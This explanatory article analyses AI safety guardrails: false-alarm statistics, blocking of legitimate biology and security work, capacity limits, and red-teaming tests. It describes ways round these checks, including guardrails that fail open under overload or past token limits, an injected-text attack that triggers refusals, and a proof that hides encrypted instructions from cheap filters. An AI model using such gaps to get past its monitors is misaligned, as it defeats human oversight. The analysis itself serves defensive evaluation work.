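The 0.38 points and the 0.05% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the new design cut false alarms by a factor of more than seven. The 0.38 points were an increase in refusals, so they leave out any request that the model would have refused anyway. They also represent only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, so the true figure could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The 0.05% is a share of queries rather than conversations, and one conversation can contain many queries.

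More importantly, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the apparent fall must therefore come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps different training data, thresholds or traffic. The final system refused slightly more traffic than two intermediate designs, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%, but it needed less computation and resisted attacks better.

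None of these figures is a false positive rate, because nobody labelled the traffic. A flag rate includes the correct flags too:

flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

When only ten requests per million are harmful, correct flags add little to the flag rate. The guardrail in the opening example has a flag rate of 0.0509% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. If the true base rate were 300 per million, however, correct flags would make up 0.027% of all traffic, so a flag rate of 0.05% would imply a false positive rate of only 0.023% and a precision of 54%. The flag rate therefore gives a good upper limit on the false positive rate but almost no information about precision.

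An operator can estimate precision by having people label a sample of the flagged requests. Recall is much harder to estimate from real traffic because misses are so rare among the unflagged requests. In the opening example, there is only one miss among more than 999,000 unflagged requests.

Users also never see the verdicts in a shadow deployment, so they don't react to them. In live use, someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it and send it again, which could produce more false flags.

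### Why open guardrails appear so much worse

Guardrails that anyone can download seem to have much higher false positive rates than Anthropic's 0.05%. On short texts, tests by ServiceNow and by Chen and colleagues found typical rates of 5% to 14%, which at face value are 100 to 300 times higher.

Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of harmless items. Benchmark designers include harmless text that is hard to classify, because easy items such as recipes reveal little about a guardrail's accuracy. Most production traffic is easier to classify. If 1% of harmless requests concern sensitive subjects, and a guardrail flags 5% of those and 0.001% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is 0.051%. The same guardrail could therefore have a false positive rate of 5% on a difficult benchmark and 0.05% in production.

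Sharma and colleagues set limits on added false positives that reflect this difference. They accepted at most 0.5 points on ordinary multi-turn conversations, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse.

The guardrails also differ in scope and threshold. Anthropic's published systems screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while a typical open guardrail covers many more subjects, including hate speech, violence and sexual content, where people often disagree about what is harmful. If a guardrail flags a borderline insult that a benchmark labels "harmless", the result counts as a false positive, even though another labeller might have called the insult harmful. Anthropic's researchers set their thresholds to keep refusals of ordinary chat near 0.1%, whereas benchmark tests generally use an open guardrail's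 default verdict.

A fair comparison would run both kinds of guardrail on the same traffic, for the same forbidden subjects, at thresholds that give equal recall. Without one, the figures don't show how much better Anthropic's guardrails are at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text. They also don't show that an open guardrail would have a false-alarm rate of 0.05% at its default setting.

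### Biology and security work as natural decoys

Some users can face a much higher false-alarm rate than the overall 0.05%. In the example with 1% sensitive traffic, a person whose work requests fall in that 1% has one in 20 of them wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that their guardrails' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their fine-tuned classifier did.

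Harmless and dangerous requests can share methods as well as vocabulary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work is an unintentional decoy, because it may contain the same steps as a dangerous request and differ only in purpose, which the text may not reveal. People with harmful aims can also describe their work as ordinary research, so an innocent explanation is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

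Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing most affected users would be legitimate. It argued that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it reported that an updated classifier had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. The team had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples.

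An 85% reduction is a big improvement for users, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. If 1 in 100 blocked requests was harmful before the update, and the new classifier still catches all of those, about 1 in 15 blocked requests is harmful now. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content (content that could be used for good or bad ends). The model still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on it.

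Those last blocks are not errors by Anthropic's definition, because the classifier is meant to catch dual-use work no matter who is doing it, though a vaccine researcher would probably call them errors. False positive rates depend on this definition, so a company can lower its reported rate by widening the category it intends to block.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a compromise. The model will search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic is therefore blocking the group of requests with the higher base rate of harm. The rule also blocks some people who have good reasons to examine compiled programs,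 as the company acknowledges.

Changes like this can greatly affect how often safeguards trigger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's safeguards triggered on 42% of the FrontierBench benchmark with Fable 5 but only 5% with Opus 5, a somewhat less capable model with looser safeguards. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on it. These differences partly reflect what each company chose to block, so they don't show which classifiers are more accurate.

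### What happens to a flagged user

Fable 5.1's system card says that false alarms will continue. Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, which blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic tested the effect on a sample of real cybersecurity sessions that a language model had classified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

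On most interfaces, flagged cybersecurity requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers triggered so consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that the company treats Fable 5.1 as no more capable than Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 5. A wrongly flagged user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so each false alarm does less harm and a low threshold is easier to justify.

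According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), someone using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review an action that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards have flagged, but if a company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. A false alarm could then waste a lot of work when an agent has been running unattended for hours.

Professionals can also apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and the company plans to add it to a similar programme for security work. Harmful requests should be much rarer among verified researchers than among the public, so nearly every flag on their work would be false, and relaxing the threshold for them should let little harm through. The main risk is that an impostor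 passes the vetting or someone steals a verified user's account.

Repeated flags can be a problem for users without such access if the operator acts against whole accounts, as OpenAI does in some cases. A virologist's requests resemble one another, so a classifier that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. Ten flags on one account are therefore weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false alarms were independent, and counting flags without looking at their content would put specialists at particular risk.

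Users can object to a wrongful flag only if they know about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally described a safeguard that made the model less effective on requests about building advanced language models. According to a passage from that version quoted in a Hacker News comment, this safeguard would be invisible to users, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity. Someone wrongly flagged would have received worse help with no explanation. Anthropic revised the card two days after publication, and its changelog describes a safeguard that switches to an Opus model instead.

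### False alarms that someone causes on purpose

The false alarms described so far were accidental. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested whether an attacker could cause them deliberately to cut someone else off from an AI service. In the main setting, the attacker has tampered with the software that prepares a victim's requests so that it adds a short piece of text to each one. The text doesn't look obviously dangerous to a person, but it makes the guardrail flag the whole request.

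The team tested the attack on harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. When the attacker had access to the guardrail's parameters, which are public for open models, Llama Guard 3 blocked over 97% of these requests in the attack's most effective settings. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard.

Without access to a model's parameters, the attack blocked between 51% and 87% of requests to Llama Guard 3, and under 16% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists because of its reasoning ability. The attack may also have triggered GPT-4o's own trained refusals rather than a separate guardrail. GPT-4o's parameters are secret, so its low figure comes only from this weaker form of the attack.

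The attack worked best when the victim's request was short. This looks like dilution again, except that here the victim's text dilutes the attack and so prevents a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences on Llama Guard and the chat model Vicuna. One randomly alters parts of the text before checking it, and the other optimises a protective prompt to counteract the attacker's text. Both made the attack less successful, but they also made the guardrails much less accurate on ordinary requests, with recall below 30% and a false positive rate above 10%. If ten in every million requests were harmful, a guardrail with those rates would raise over 100,000 false flags for every three correct ones.

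The attack is hard to set up, because the attacker must first get into the victim's software or trick the victim into adopting an altered template. Someone with that much access could do other damage, although a stream of refusals is harder to trace than a crash. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting the software in the usual ways and inspecting it by hand when an unusual number of requests fail.

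## When there is more to check than the system can handle

An accurate guardrail is of little use if it can't finish its checks in time. A product launch, a customer who uploads an archive, or a deliberate flood of requests can bring in more text than the available machines can process. The operator then has to keep users waiting, let unchecked text through, or block it.

### Waiting times near full capacity

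Engineers model a system like this as a queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of requests per second. The service time, S, is how long one check takes on average once it starts. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the time that the checking machine is busy:

ρ = λ × S

If a check takes 0.1 seconds, one machine can handle ten requests per second, and five requests per second give a utilisation of 50%. Some requests still have to wait, because they arrive at uneven intervals. For one machine, random arrivals and checks whose lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), the standard formula is:

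average wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table uses a service time of 0.1 seconds. Its last column gives the share of checks that finish more than two seconds after the request arrives.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Average wait | Later than 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.1 s | 0.005% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 s | 1.8% |
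| 9 | 90% | 0.9 s | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 s | 37% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 s | 82% |

Raising the load from 5 to 8 requests per second adds 0.3 seconds to the average wait, while raising it from 9 to 9.9 adds 9 seconds. Above 10, requests arrive faster than the system can check them, and the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. At 11 requests per second, about 60 requests are waiting after a minute, and a new one waits about 6 seconds.

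Large operators can run closer to full capacity because many machines share one queue. With 100 machines at 90% utilisation, the average wait is only about two milliseconds, since some machine is nearly always about to finish. But sharing a queue doesn't help once requests arrive faster than the machines can check them. If 1,100 requests per second reach machines that can check 1,000, then after the first minute a new request waits about six seconds.

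Waits are also longer when a few checks take far more time than the rest. Suppose 99% of checks take 0.05 seconds and 1%, on very long documents, take five seconds. The average is still about 0.1 seconds, so five requests per second still keep one machine busy half the time. But a more general formula puts the average wait at 1.3 seconds instead of 0.1:

average wait = λ × (average squared service time) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

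Squaring gives the five-second checks most of the weight, which makes sense because everyone who arrives behind a long document has to wait for it. The operator can send long documents to separate machines so that they don't hold up short messages.

### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade gives most requests only a check that takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues describe one with two thresholds. A probe first scores every request. The request passes if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and the system flags it immediately if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score is in between, a language model reads the request and decides.

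A cascade for chemistry might have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9. A request for a pancake recipe might score 0.01 and pass. An open request for help making a poison gas might score 0.97, and the system would block it. The question about which household cleaners must never be mixed might score 0.4, so the language model would read it and, if it works properly, let it through.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model, which uses more compute, and leaves fewer decisions to the probe. The language model receives only the requests that score between the thresholds, so it can't correct the probe's misses below the lower threshold or its false alarms above the upper one.

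The cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic have a lower threshold but no upper one. A first-stage score above the threshold triggers a second check instead of a block, so the first stage can flag many harmless requests without refusing them. In the first version, the team set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing.

If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the system escalates a share e of all requests, then:

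average cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first version, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and the system escalated about 10% of traffic. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that used by a second-stage check. The first stage accounted for about 77% of this average because it ran on all traffic, even though each of its checks used less compute than a second-stage check.

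This system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier it replaced, mainly because of its updated second-stage classifier. That classifier alone gave a threefold saving, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula suggests that the cascade should have saved a factor of 2.3, so the published compute ratios are probably rough.

The later version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average computation falls to about 0.055 of a second-stage check. This is about an eighth of the earlier figure of 0.43, which matches the reduction the team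 reports. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the later version reduced computation more than 40-fold.

Detection doesn't seem to have become worse. Testers found five serious weaknesses in the first cascade over 569,000 queries and one in the later version over 198,000. The single exchange classifier had about the same rate of weaknesses per query as the first cascade. These counts are too small to rank the three systems. However, the weaknesses in the first cascade took less time to find, 33 hours on average. Experts outside the bug-bounty programme also found general ways past it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

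Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade had a lower test loss (their weighted sum of misses and false alarms) than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe is more accurate than Flash when the probe's scores are extreme.

The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars overlap for most of the settings and the team used the test results to find the best points, which tends to make those points look slightly better than they are. The fraction of one fiftieth depends on the mix of requests, though. A service for security professionals would probably have more scores between the two thresholds and so save less.

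### When borderline traffic quadruples

A cascade's capacity depends on what share of requests look borderline, and that can change quickly. After a chemical accident, for instance, many people might ask about toxic gases on the same afternoon. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests per second and normally escalates 10% of them, or 100 per second. Its second stage can check 200 per second, so it runs at half capacity. If the escalated share rises to 40% while total traffic stays the same, the second stage receives 400 requests per second, twice what it can check.

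With Anthropic's first cost ratio, average cost rises 69%, from 0.43 to 0.73 of a second-stage check. The second stage now receives 400 requests per second, twice what it can check, and an operator who watched only the total bill might miss this overload. After one minute, 12,000 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait another minute. To handle this surge without a growing queue, the second stage would have to be running below 25% utilisation before the surge.

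A cascade with a probe is proportionally more sensitive to the escalation rate, because the second stage uses nearly all of its compute. If the escalated share quadruples, compute use roughly quadruples too. But it starts so low that even at 40% escalation, the cascade would use slightly less compute than the two-classifier version did at 10%.

Adding machines is the only response that keeps every check and serves every user. To bring utilisation back to 50%, the operator would need a second stage four times as large. Renting and starting machines can take minutes, and the queue keeps growing in the meantime. If the operator keeps spare machines ready for a surge instead, they sit idle most of the time.

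Load shedding means refusing some of the work so that the rest gets done on time. In the example, the second stage has to leave at least 200 of the 400 escalated requests unchecked each second, and somewhat more to keep waits short. If it skips requests at random and lets them through, the system misses about half of the harmful requests among the 400.

Raising the lower threshold reduces load more selectively than dropping requests at random, because it drops the requests with the lowest scores. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests that the first stage escalates score in the upper half of all escalated requests. Raising the threshold enough to halve the number of escalated requests would then miss 10% of those harmful requests, while random dropping would miss 50%. The advantage shrinks if the harmful passages are in long documents, because filler tends to lower the documents' scores. In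 a cascade with an upper threshold, lowering that threshold also reduces the language model's load, but it blocks more borderline requests without the model reading them.

A rate limit on each account works well if a few accounts cause the surge. If 30 accounts each send ten borderline requests per second, a limit of one per second cuts their total from 300 to 30 and returns the second stage to 65% utilisation. The limit doesn't help when 300 different people ask one question each, and anyone with many accounts can get around it by spreading requests among them. It also restricts customers most when their legitimate work is all borderline.

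AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets a limit on requests to the models it hosts, and all the software on an account shares that limit. One busy program can therefore use up the requests available to the others.

These responses work best together. Until new machines are running, an account limit can stop a flood from a few senders, and a temporarily higher threshold can help the system cope.

### Failing open and failing closed

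The operator also has to decide whether a request whose check doesn't finish should pass (failing open) or be blocked (failing closed).

If the surge in the example lasts an hour and ten requests in every million are harmful, the service receives 3.6 million requests, 36 of them harmful. If the first stage escalates all 36 and the second stage can check only half of what it receives, failing open lets about 18 harmful requests through unchecked. Failing closed stops those 18 but also blocks almost 720,000 harmless requests, about 40,000 for each harmful one. Blocking that many would be absurd for most subjects, though perhaps not for biological weapons, especially if the block only delays the answer.

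The calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more common during an overload than at other times. But if the guardrail fails open, someone who can cause or notice an overload has a reason to send harmful requests then. If it fails closed, a flood of requests can shut out ordinary users. A guardrail's behaviour under load is therefore part of its security, as it is for network monitors.

An overloaded system has options between allowing every unchecked request and blocking them all. The first stage has already scored every request, so the system can allow unchecked requests with low scores and block those with high ones. It can also block unchecked requests only on the most dangerous subjects, or send unchecked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does with many blocked requests.

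### What cloud providers do

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The software that sent the request receives the usual success code, along with an error message in a separate field saying that the content wasn't filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that error. Software that doesn't check will treat an unfiltered answer as one that passed.

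Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, also fails open when it screens traffic for Gemini models on the company's agent platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, which can expose unscreened prompts and responses. However, a request fails if it reaches a region that lacks the customer's chosen screening template, and in blocking mode the service still reports quota and permission problems.

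Some content goes unscreened even when everything is working. The same integration doesn't screen PDFs and other uploaded documents, so a developer has to send those to Model Armor directly. Model Armor doesn't scan files or images larger than 4 MB, and it checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text.

In Model Armor, Google Cloud sets a limit of 65,536 tokens, or roughly 49,000 English words, for the filters that detect harmful content and attempts to override a model's instructions. If a longer text produces no match, the filter returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". This distinction is sensible, but the developer has to act on it. Software that blocks only on "match found" will fail open and let the text through.

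An earlier version of Google Cloud's documentation listed a much lower limit of 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 words, which a long report easily exceeds. The current limit would cover the longest texts in LongGuard, which are about 43,000 tokens long, but that doesn't guarantee that the filter would detect a small harmful passage in a text of that length.

Providers also limit the number of checks. Google Cloud allows each project 1,200 Model Armor queries per minute by default, an average of 20 per second. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default of 1,500 guardrail checks per minute for each account and region, and warns that a sudden burst can be refused even when the total is below the limit. AWS set a higher limit for a separate guardrail function, doubling it from 25 to 50 calls per second, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025).

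When AWS refuses a check, the developer's software receives an error and must handle the unchecked text. AWS recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt before trying again. Software that retries immediately adds to the load that caused the refusal, and if thousands of programs do this at the same time, a short burst can turn into a long overload.

Operators who stream answers must make a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. The default mode holds back each part of an answer until the guardrail has scanned it. The asynchronous mode shows text immediately and scans it in the background, so users may see harmful content before the scan finishes. An overload delays answers in the default mode and lets users see more unscanned text in the asynchronous mode. If a model writes 50 tokens per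 second, users see ten tokens during a check that takes 0.2 seconds in total, and 100 during one that takes two seconds.

So in many cases, a company that buys a guardrail from a cloud provider makes the final choice between failing open and failing closed, perhaps without noticing. It can find out which it has chosen by cutting off the guardrail in a test system and watching what its own software does.

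### Time and token budgets

Some guardrails write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and certain inputs can make that reasoning so long that the guardrail becomes very slow. A time or token budget stops a check after a set number of seconds or tokens.

A time budget for each check shortens the wait for everyone in the queue. In the earlier example, where 1% of checks took five seconds, the average wait was 1.3 seconds. If the operator stops every check after one second, the average wait falls to about 0.04 seconds. But 1% of checks then end without a normal verdict, so the operator again has to decide whether to fail open or closed.

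If the operator stops a guardrail's reasoning early, they can still get a verdict by making it answer with what it has worked out so far, or by comparing its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at that point. This verdict may be less reliable, and the checks that run out of budget are probably more often hard or long cases, which tend to need more reasoning. Running out of budget can be common, as it was for GPT-oss-20B in the tests by She and colleagues.

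A model can also exceed its token budget. Kramár and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning budget to the minimum of 128 tokens, but it often produced significantly more. Even though their cost estimates treated those tokens as free, Flash gave better results than Pro at every level of cost. An operator who needs a guaranteed maximum should therefore enforce it in the surrounding software as well as setting it in the model.

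Limits on the number of requests don't control this kind of load, because one request can need thousands of times as much work as another. A project that uses its full Model Armor quota of 1,200 queries per minute could be submitting 1,200 short questions or nearly 80 million tokens of documents. A limit on each account's total tokens or computing time reflects the work more closely. AWS applies both token and request limits to the models it hosts.

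### Human review

In many cascades, human review is the last and smallest stage. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's software checks flagged content for patterns, such as how often a customer's prompts trigger the filter and how severe the content is. Microsoft says authorised employees may then assess the content and confirm or correct the automatic decision. They need a manager's approval to see the data and must use secure workstations, which protects customers but presumably slows each review.

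Reviewing every flag would take a large staff. A service that receives 1,000 requests per second handles 86.4 million a day. If its guardrail flags 0.05% of them, that is 43,200 flags a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so the operator would need 450 reviewers on duty every day, with no spare capacity. Five reviewers could handle 1% of the flags. The review speed here is invented, but even much faster review would leave most flags on a busy service unread.

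Backlogs also last much longer for human reviewers than for machines. Suppose ten reviewers can handle 960 cases a day and normally receive 800. If a surge brings 3,200 cases in one day, 2,240 will be left over. On a normal day, the team can clear only 160 more cases than it receives, so catching up takes two weeks. Hiring takes longer than that, and tired or hurried reviewers may make more mistakes.

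An operator can reduce the load by reviewing accounts instead of single messages, since one decision may settle dozens of flags. It can also review the most severe cases first and only a sample of the rest, which keeps staff time fixed however many flags there are. The system has usually answered or blocked a request before a person reviews it, so human review mostly affects what happens to the account and how developers improve the classifier.

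### A theorem about cheap filters

Limited capacity gives operators a reason to use guardrails that need much less compute than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such guardrail can work by checking prompts.

The theorem assumes a filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's developers can send the model prompts and study the answers, but once in use the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It must also accept harmless prompts with high probability, because a filter that rejected everything would be trivially safe. The harmless prompts must be too varied to list.

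The proof also needs time-lock puzzles to exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and running many computers in parallel doesn't speed it up. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. Ball and colleagues use a design from 1996, which asks for the remainder when a huge power is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers

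Anyone can find the answer by starting with r and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the answer is 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. The shortcut is still fast with very large primes and a large t, but everyone else has to do all the squarings.

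Ball and colleagues construct a model and a set of harmful prompts for it. Each prompt looks like ordinary text but contains an encrypted instruction, and the key is the solution to a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, and without the solution it can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. Since the filter must accept nearly all the harmless prompts, it also accepts nearly all the harmful ones.

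This proves that at least one such model exists, but not that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack in which thieves stole over $60 million through what had seemed a purely theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces a model that decodes and obeys hidden instructions.

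The theorem doesn't cover some of the guardrails in this section. It applies to filters without access to the model's internals, whereas a probe reads the model's activations. It also doesn't apply when an operator checks prompts with a model as capable as the one being guarded. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who trusts such a model could use it in place of the untrusted one, but for most operators cost is the more immediate obstacle to this kind of check.

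Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for filters that check answers, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm is hidden behind a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. They point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that easy case.

Disguised requests are the closest thing in real traffic to the prompts in the proof, because they also depend on the model understanding something that the guardrail doesn't. But in Anthropic's tests the disguises made the model's answers worse, whereas the model in the proof decodes its instructions perfectly. The theorem also doesn't use a base rate or a sample of real prompts, so a guardrail that uses little compute could still catch nearly every harmful request that people actually send.

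## How robustness under load is tested

Most published guardrail scores come from fixed lists of short prompts, so they don't show how a guardrail copes with long documents, decoys or a sudden rush of requests. In a sound test, the tester first chooses the threshold on separate data, then varies one kind of load at a time. The tester includes long harmless texts as well as long harmful ones, and reports misses and false alarms separately at each length. The results should also include delay, cost and the number of answers the software couldn't read.

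### Why each step matters

Testers who choose a threshold or any other setting on the same texts they use for the final score will pick one that happens to suit those texts. When Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a fine-tuned classifier, they chose the mix that missed the fewest attacks in the test set. An equal mix did almost as well, so the choice probably improved the result only slightly.

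Choosing a version by its final test result can matter much more when there are many versions to choose from. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. For one design, that version had a weighted error of 4.5% in the final test, while the version that happened to do best in that test had 2.2%. Reporting the second version would have roughly halved the apparent error.

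A properly chosen threshold can still produce a different refusal rate on new traffic. Anthropic's researchers set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Testers therefore need to measure false alarms again on the test data.

Varying one kind of load at a time shows which kind lowers a classifier's performance, as when LongGuard compared filler with repeated passages. Kramár and colleagues made long attacks and long harmless prompts in much the same way, by adding public program code to a short request, so the code gives little clue to whether a prompt is harmful. Some probes failed on the very long prompts, but none of the prompts were between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens, so the results don't show the length at which probes start to fail.

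A test needs long harmless texts as well as long attacks, because otherwise a guardrail that flagged everything long would look perfect. One of the Gemini probes caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. A single overall score can also hide a failure to catch long attacks. The plain attention probe missed 88% of them, yet its weighted error over the whole test was 3.5%, not far above the 2.6% of the probe the team selected.

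Missing answers can also distort a test. The team at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search automatically for better attack prompts, and early versions of the scoring counted a missing answer as a successful attack. As a result, the search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The team then counted missing answers as failed attacks, but neither rule is right for every guardrail. A missing verdict lets content through if the system fails open and blocks it if the system fails closed, so testers should count missing verdicts separately.

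### How the Gemini study divides its data

Kramár and colleagues used training data to fit each probe, validation data to choose the version and threshold, and test data to produce the reported results. No prompt appears in more than one of these sets.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short traffic (harmless) | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives (harmless) | yes | no | yes |
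| Multi-turn hard negatives (harmless) | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary traffic (harmless) | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

Even the ordinary short traffic differs between sets. The training prompts come partly from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts come from another. The test prompts are all about coding, which the validation prompts exclude. These differences imitate the change in traffic that new users bring to a guardrail after launch.

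The team set the threshold using only ordinary short traffic and short attacks, counting one percentage point of false alarms as much as ten points of missed attacks. They then used the same threshold for every other kind of input.

The rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, called overtriggering in the study, measures how often the guardrail would interrupt people whose requests have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Hard negatives, such as a request to explain a famous data breach or to check code for flaws, test whether it can tell a harmless security question from an attack. In the multi-turn versions, a conversation develops like a gradual attack but never becomes malicious. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of the multi-turn ones. Averaging these rates would hide the burden on security professionals.

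The researchers left long text out of training because of its cost, so the long prompts test whether a probe trained on short ones still works. The existing jailbreaks are attacks altered with published methods for getting around safeguards. For the automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a narrative, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful, because rewriting can remove the harm. The researchers used the jailbreaks and the red-teaming attacks only for testing, to see how a guardrail handles methods it wasn't trained on.

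The two kinds of altered attack gave opposite rankings. The selected probe missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 8.7%. On the rewritten attacks, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. A test that included only published jailbreaks would have made the probe look safer than Flash.

Keeping test data separate also requires checking for hidden overlap. Kramár and colleagues removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they contained short requests that were already in the training data. Otherwise, a probe might have done well on long text just by recognising those requests.

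### How many texts are enough

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, the tester needs enough texts to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail's false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, the tester needs about 9,500 texts in total, and if two occur, about 12,600. A guardrail with a true rate of 0.03% meets the limit, but it would get through 6,000 texts without a false alarm only 17% of the time.

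These numbers apply separately to each length. Testing eight lengths would take 48,000 harmless texts, many of them very long. The Gemini study's 812 long harmless prompts already contain over 700 million tokens. The plain attention probe flagged none of them, but this shows only that its false positive rate on such prompts is probably below 0.37%. The texts also have to be independent, because ten prompts built around the same code provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

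Measuring recall takes fewer texts because testers rarely need to know it as precisely. About 400 harmful texts are enough to measure a recall of 90% to within 3 percentage points. The selected Gemini probe missed about seven of 231 long attacks, so its true miss rate on such attacks could be from about 1% to 6%. The uncertainty is greater with 61 multi-turn hard negatives, where seven false alarms are consistent with a true false-alarm rate between 5% and 22%.

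### Anthropic's red teaming

In red teaming, people try to defeat a system so that its developers can find its weaknesses. Anthropic gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a general method of getting them answered. Language models graded each answer against a list of points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's.

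Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. They divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems were tested much more than others. They count queries only from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, since some people may have joined to use the model for free.

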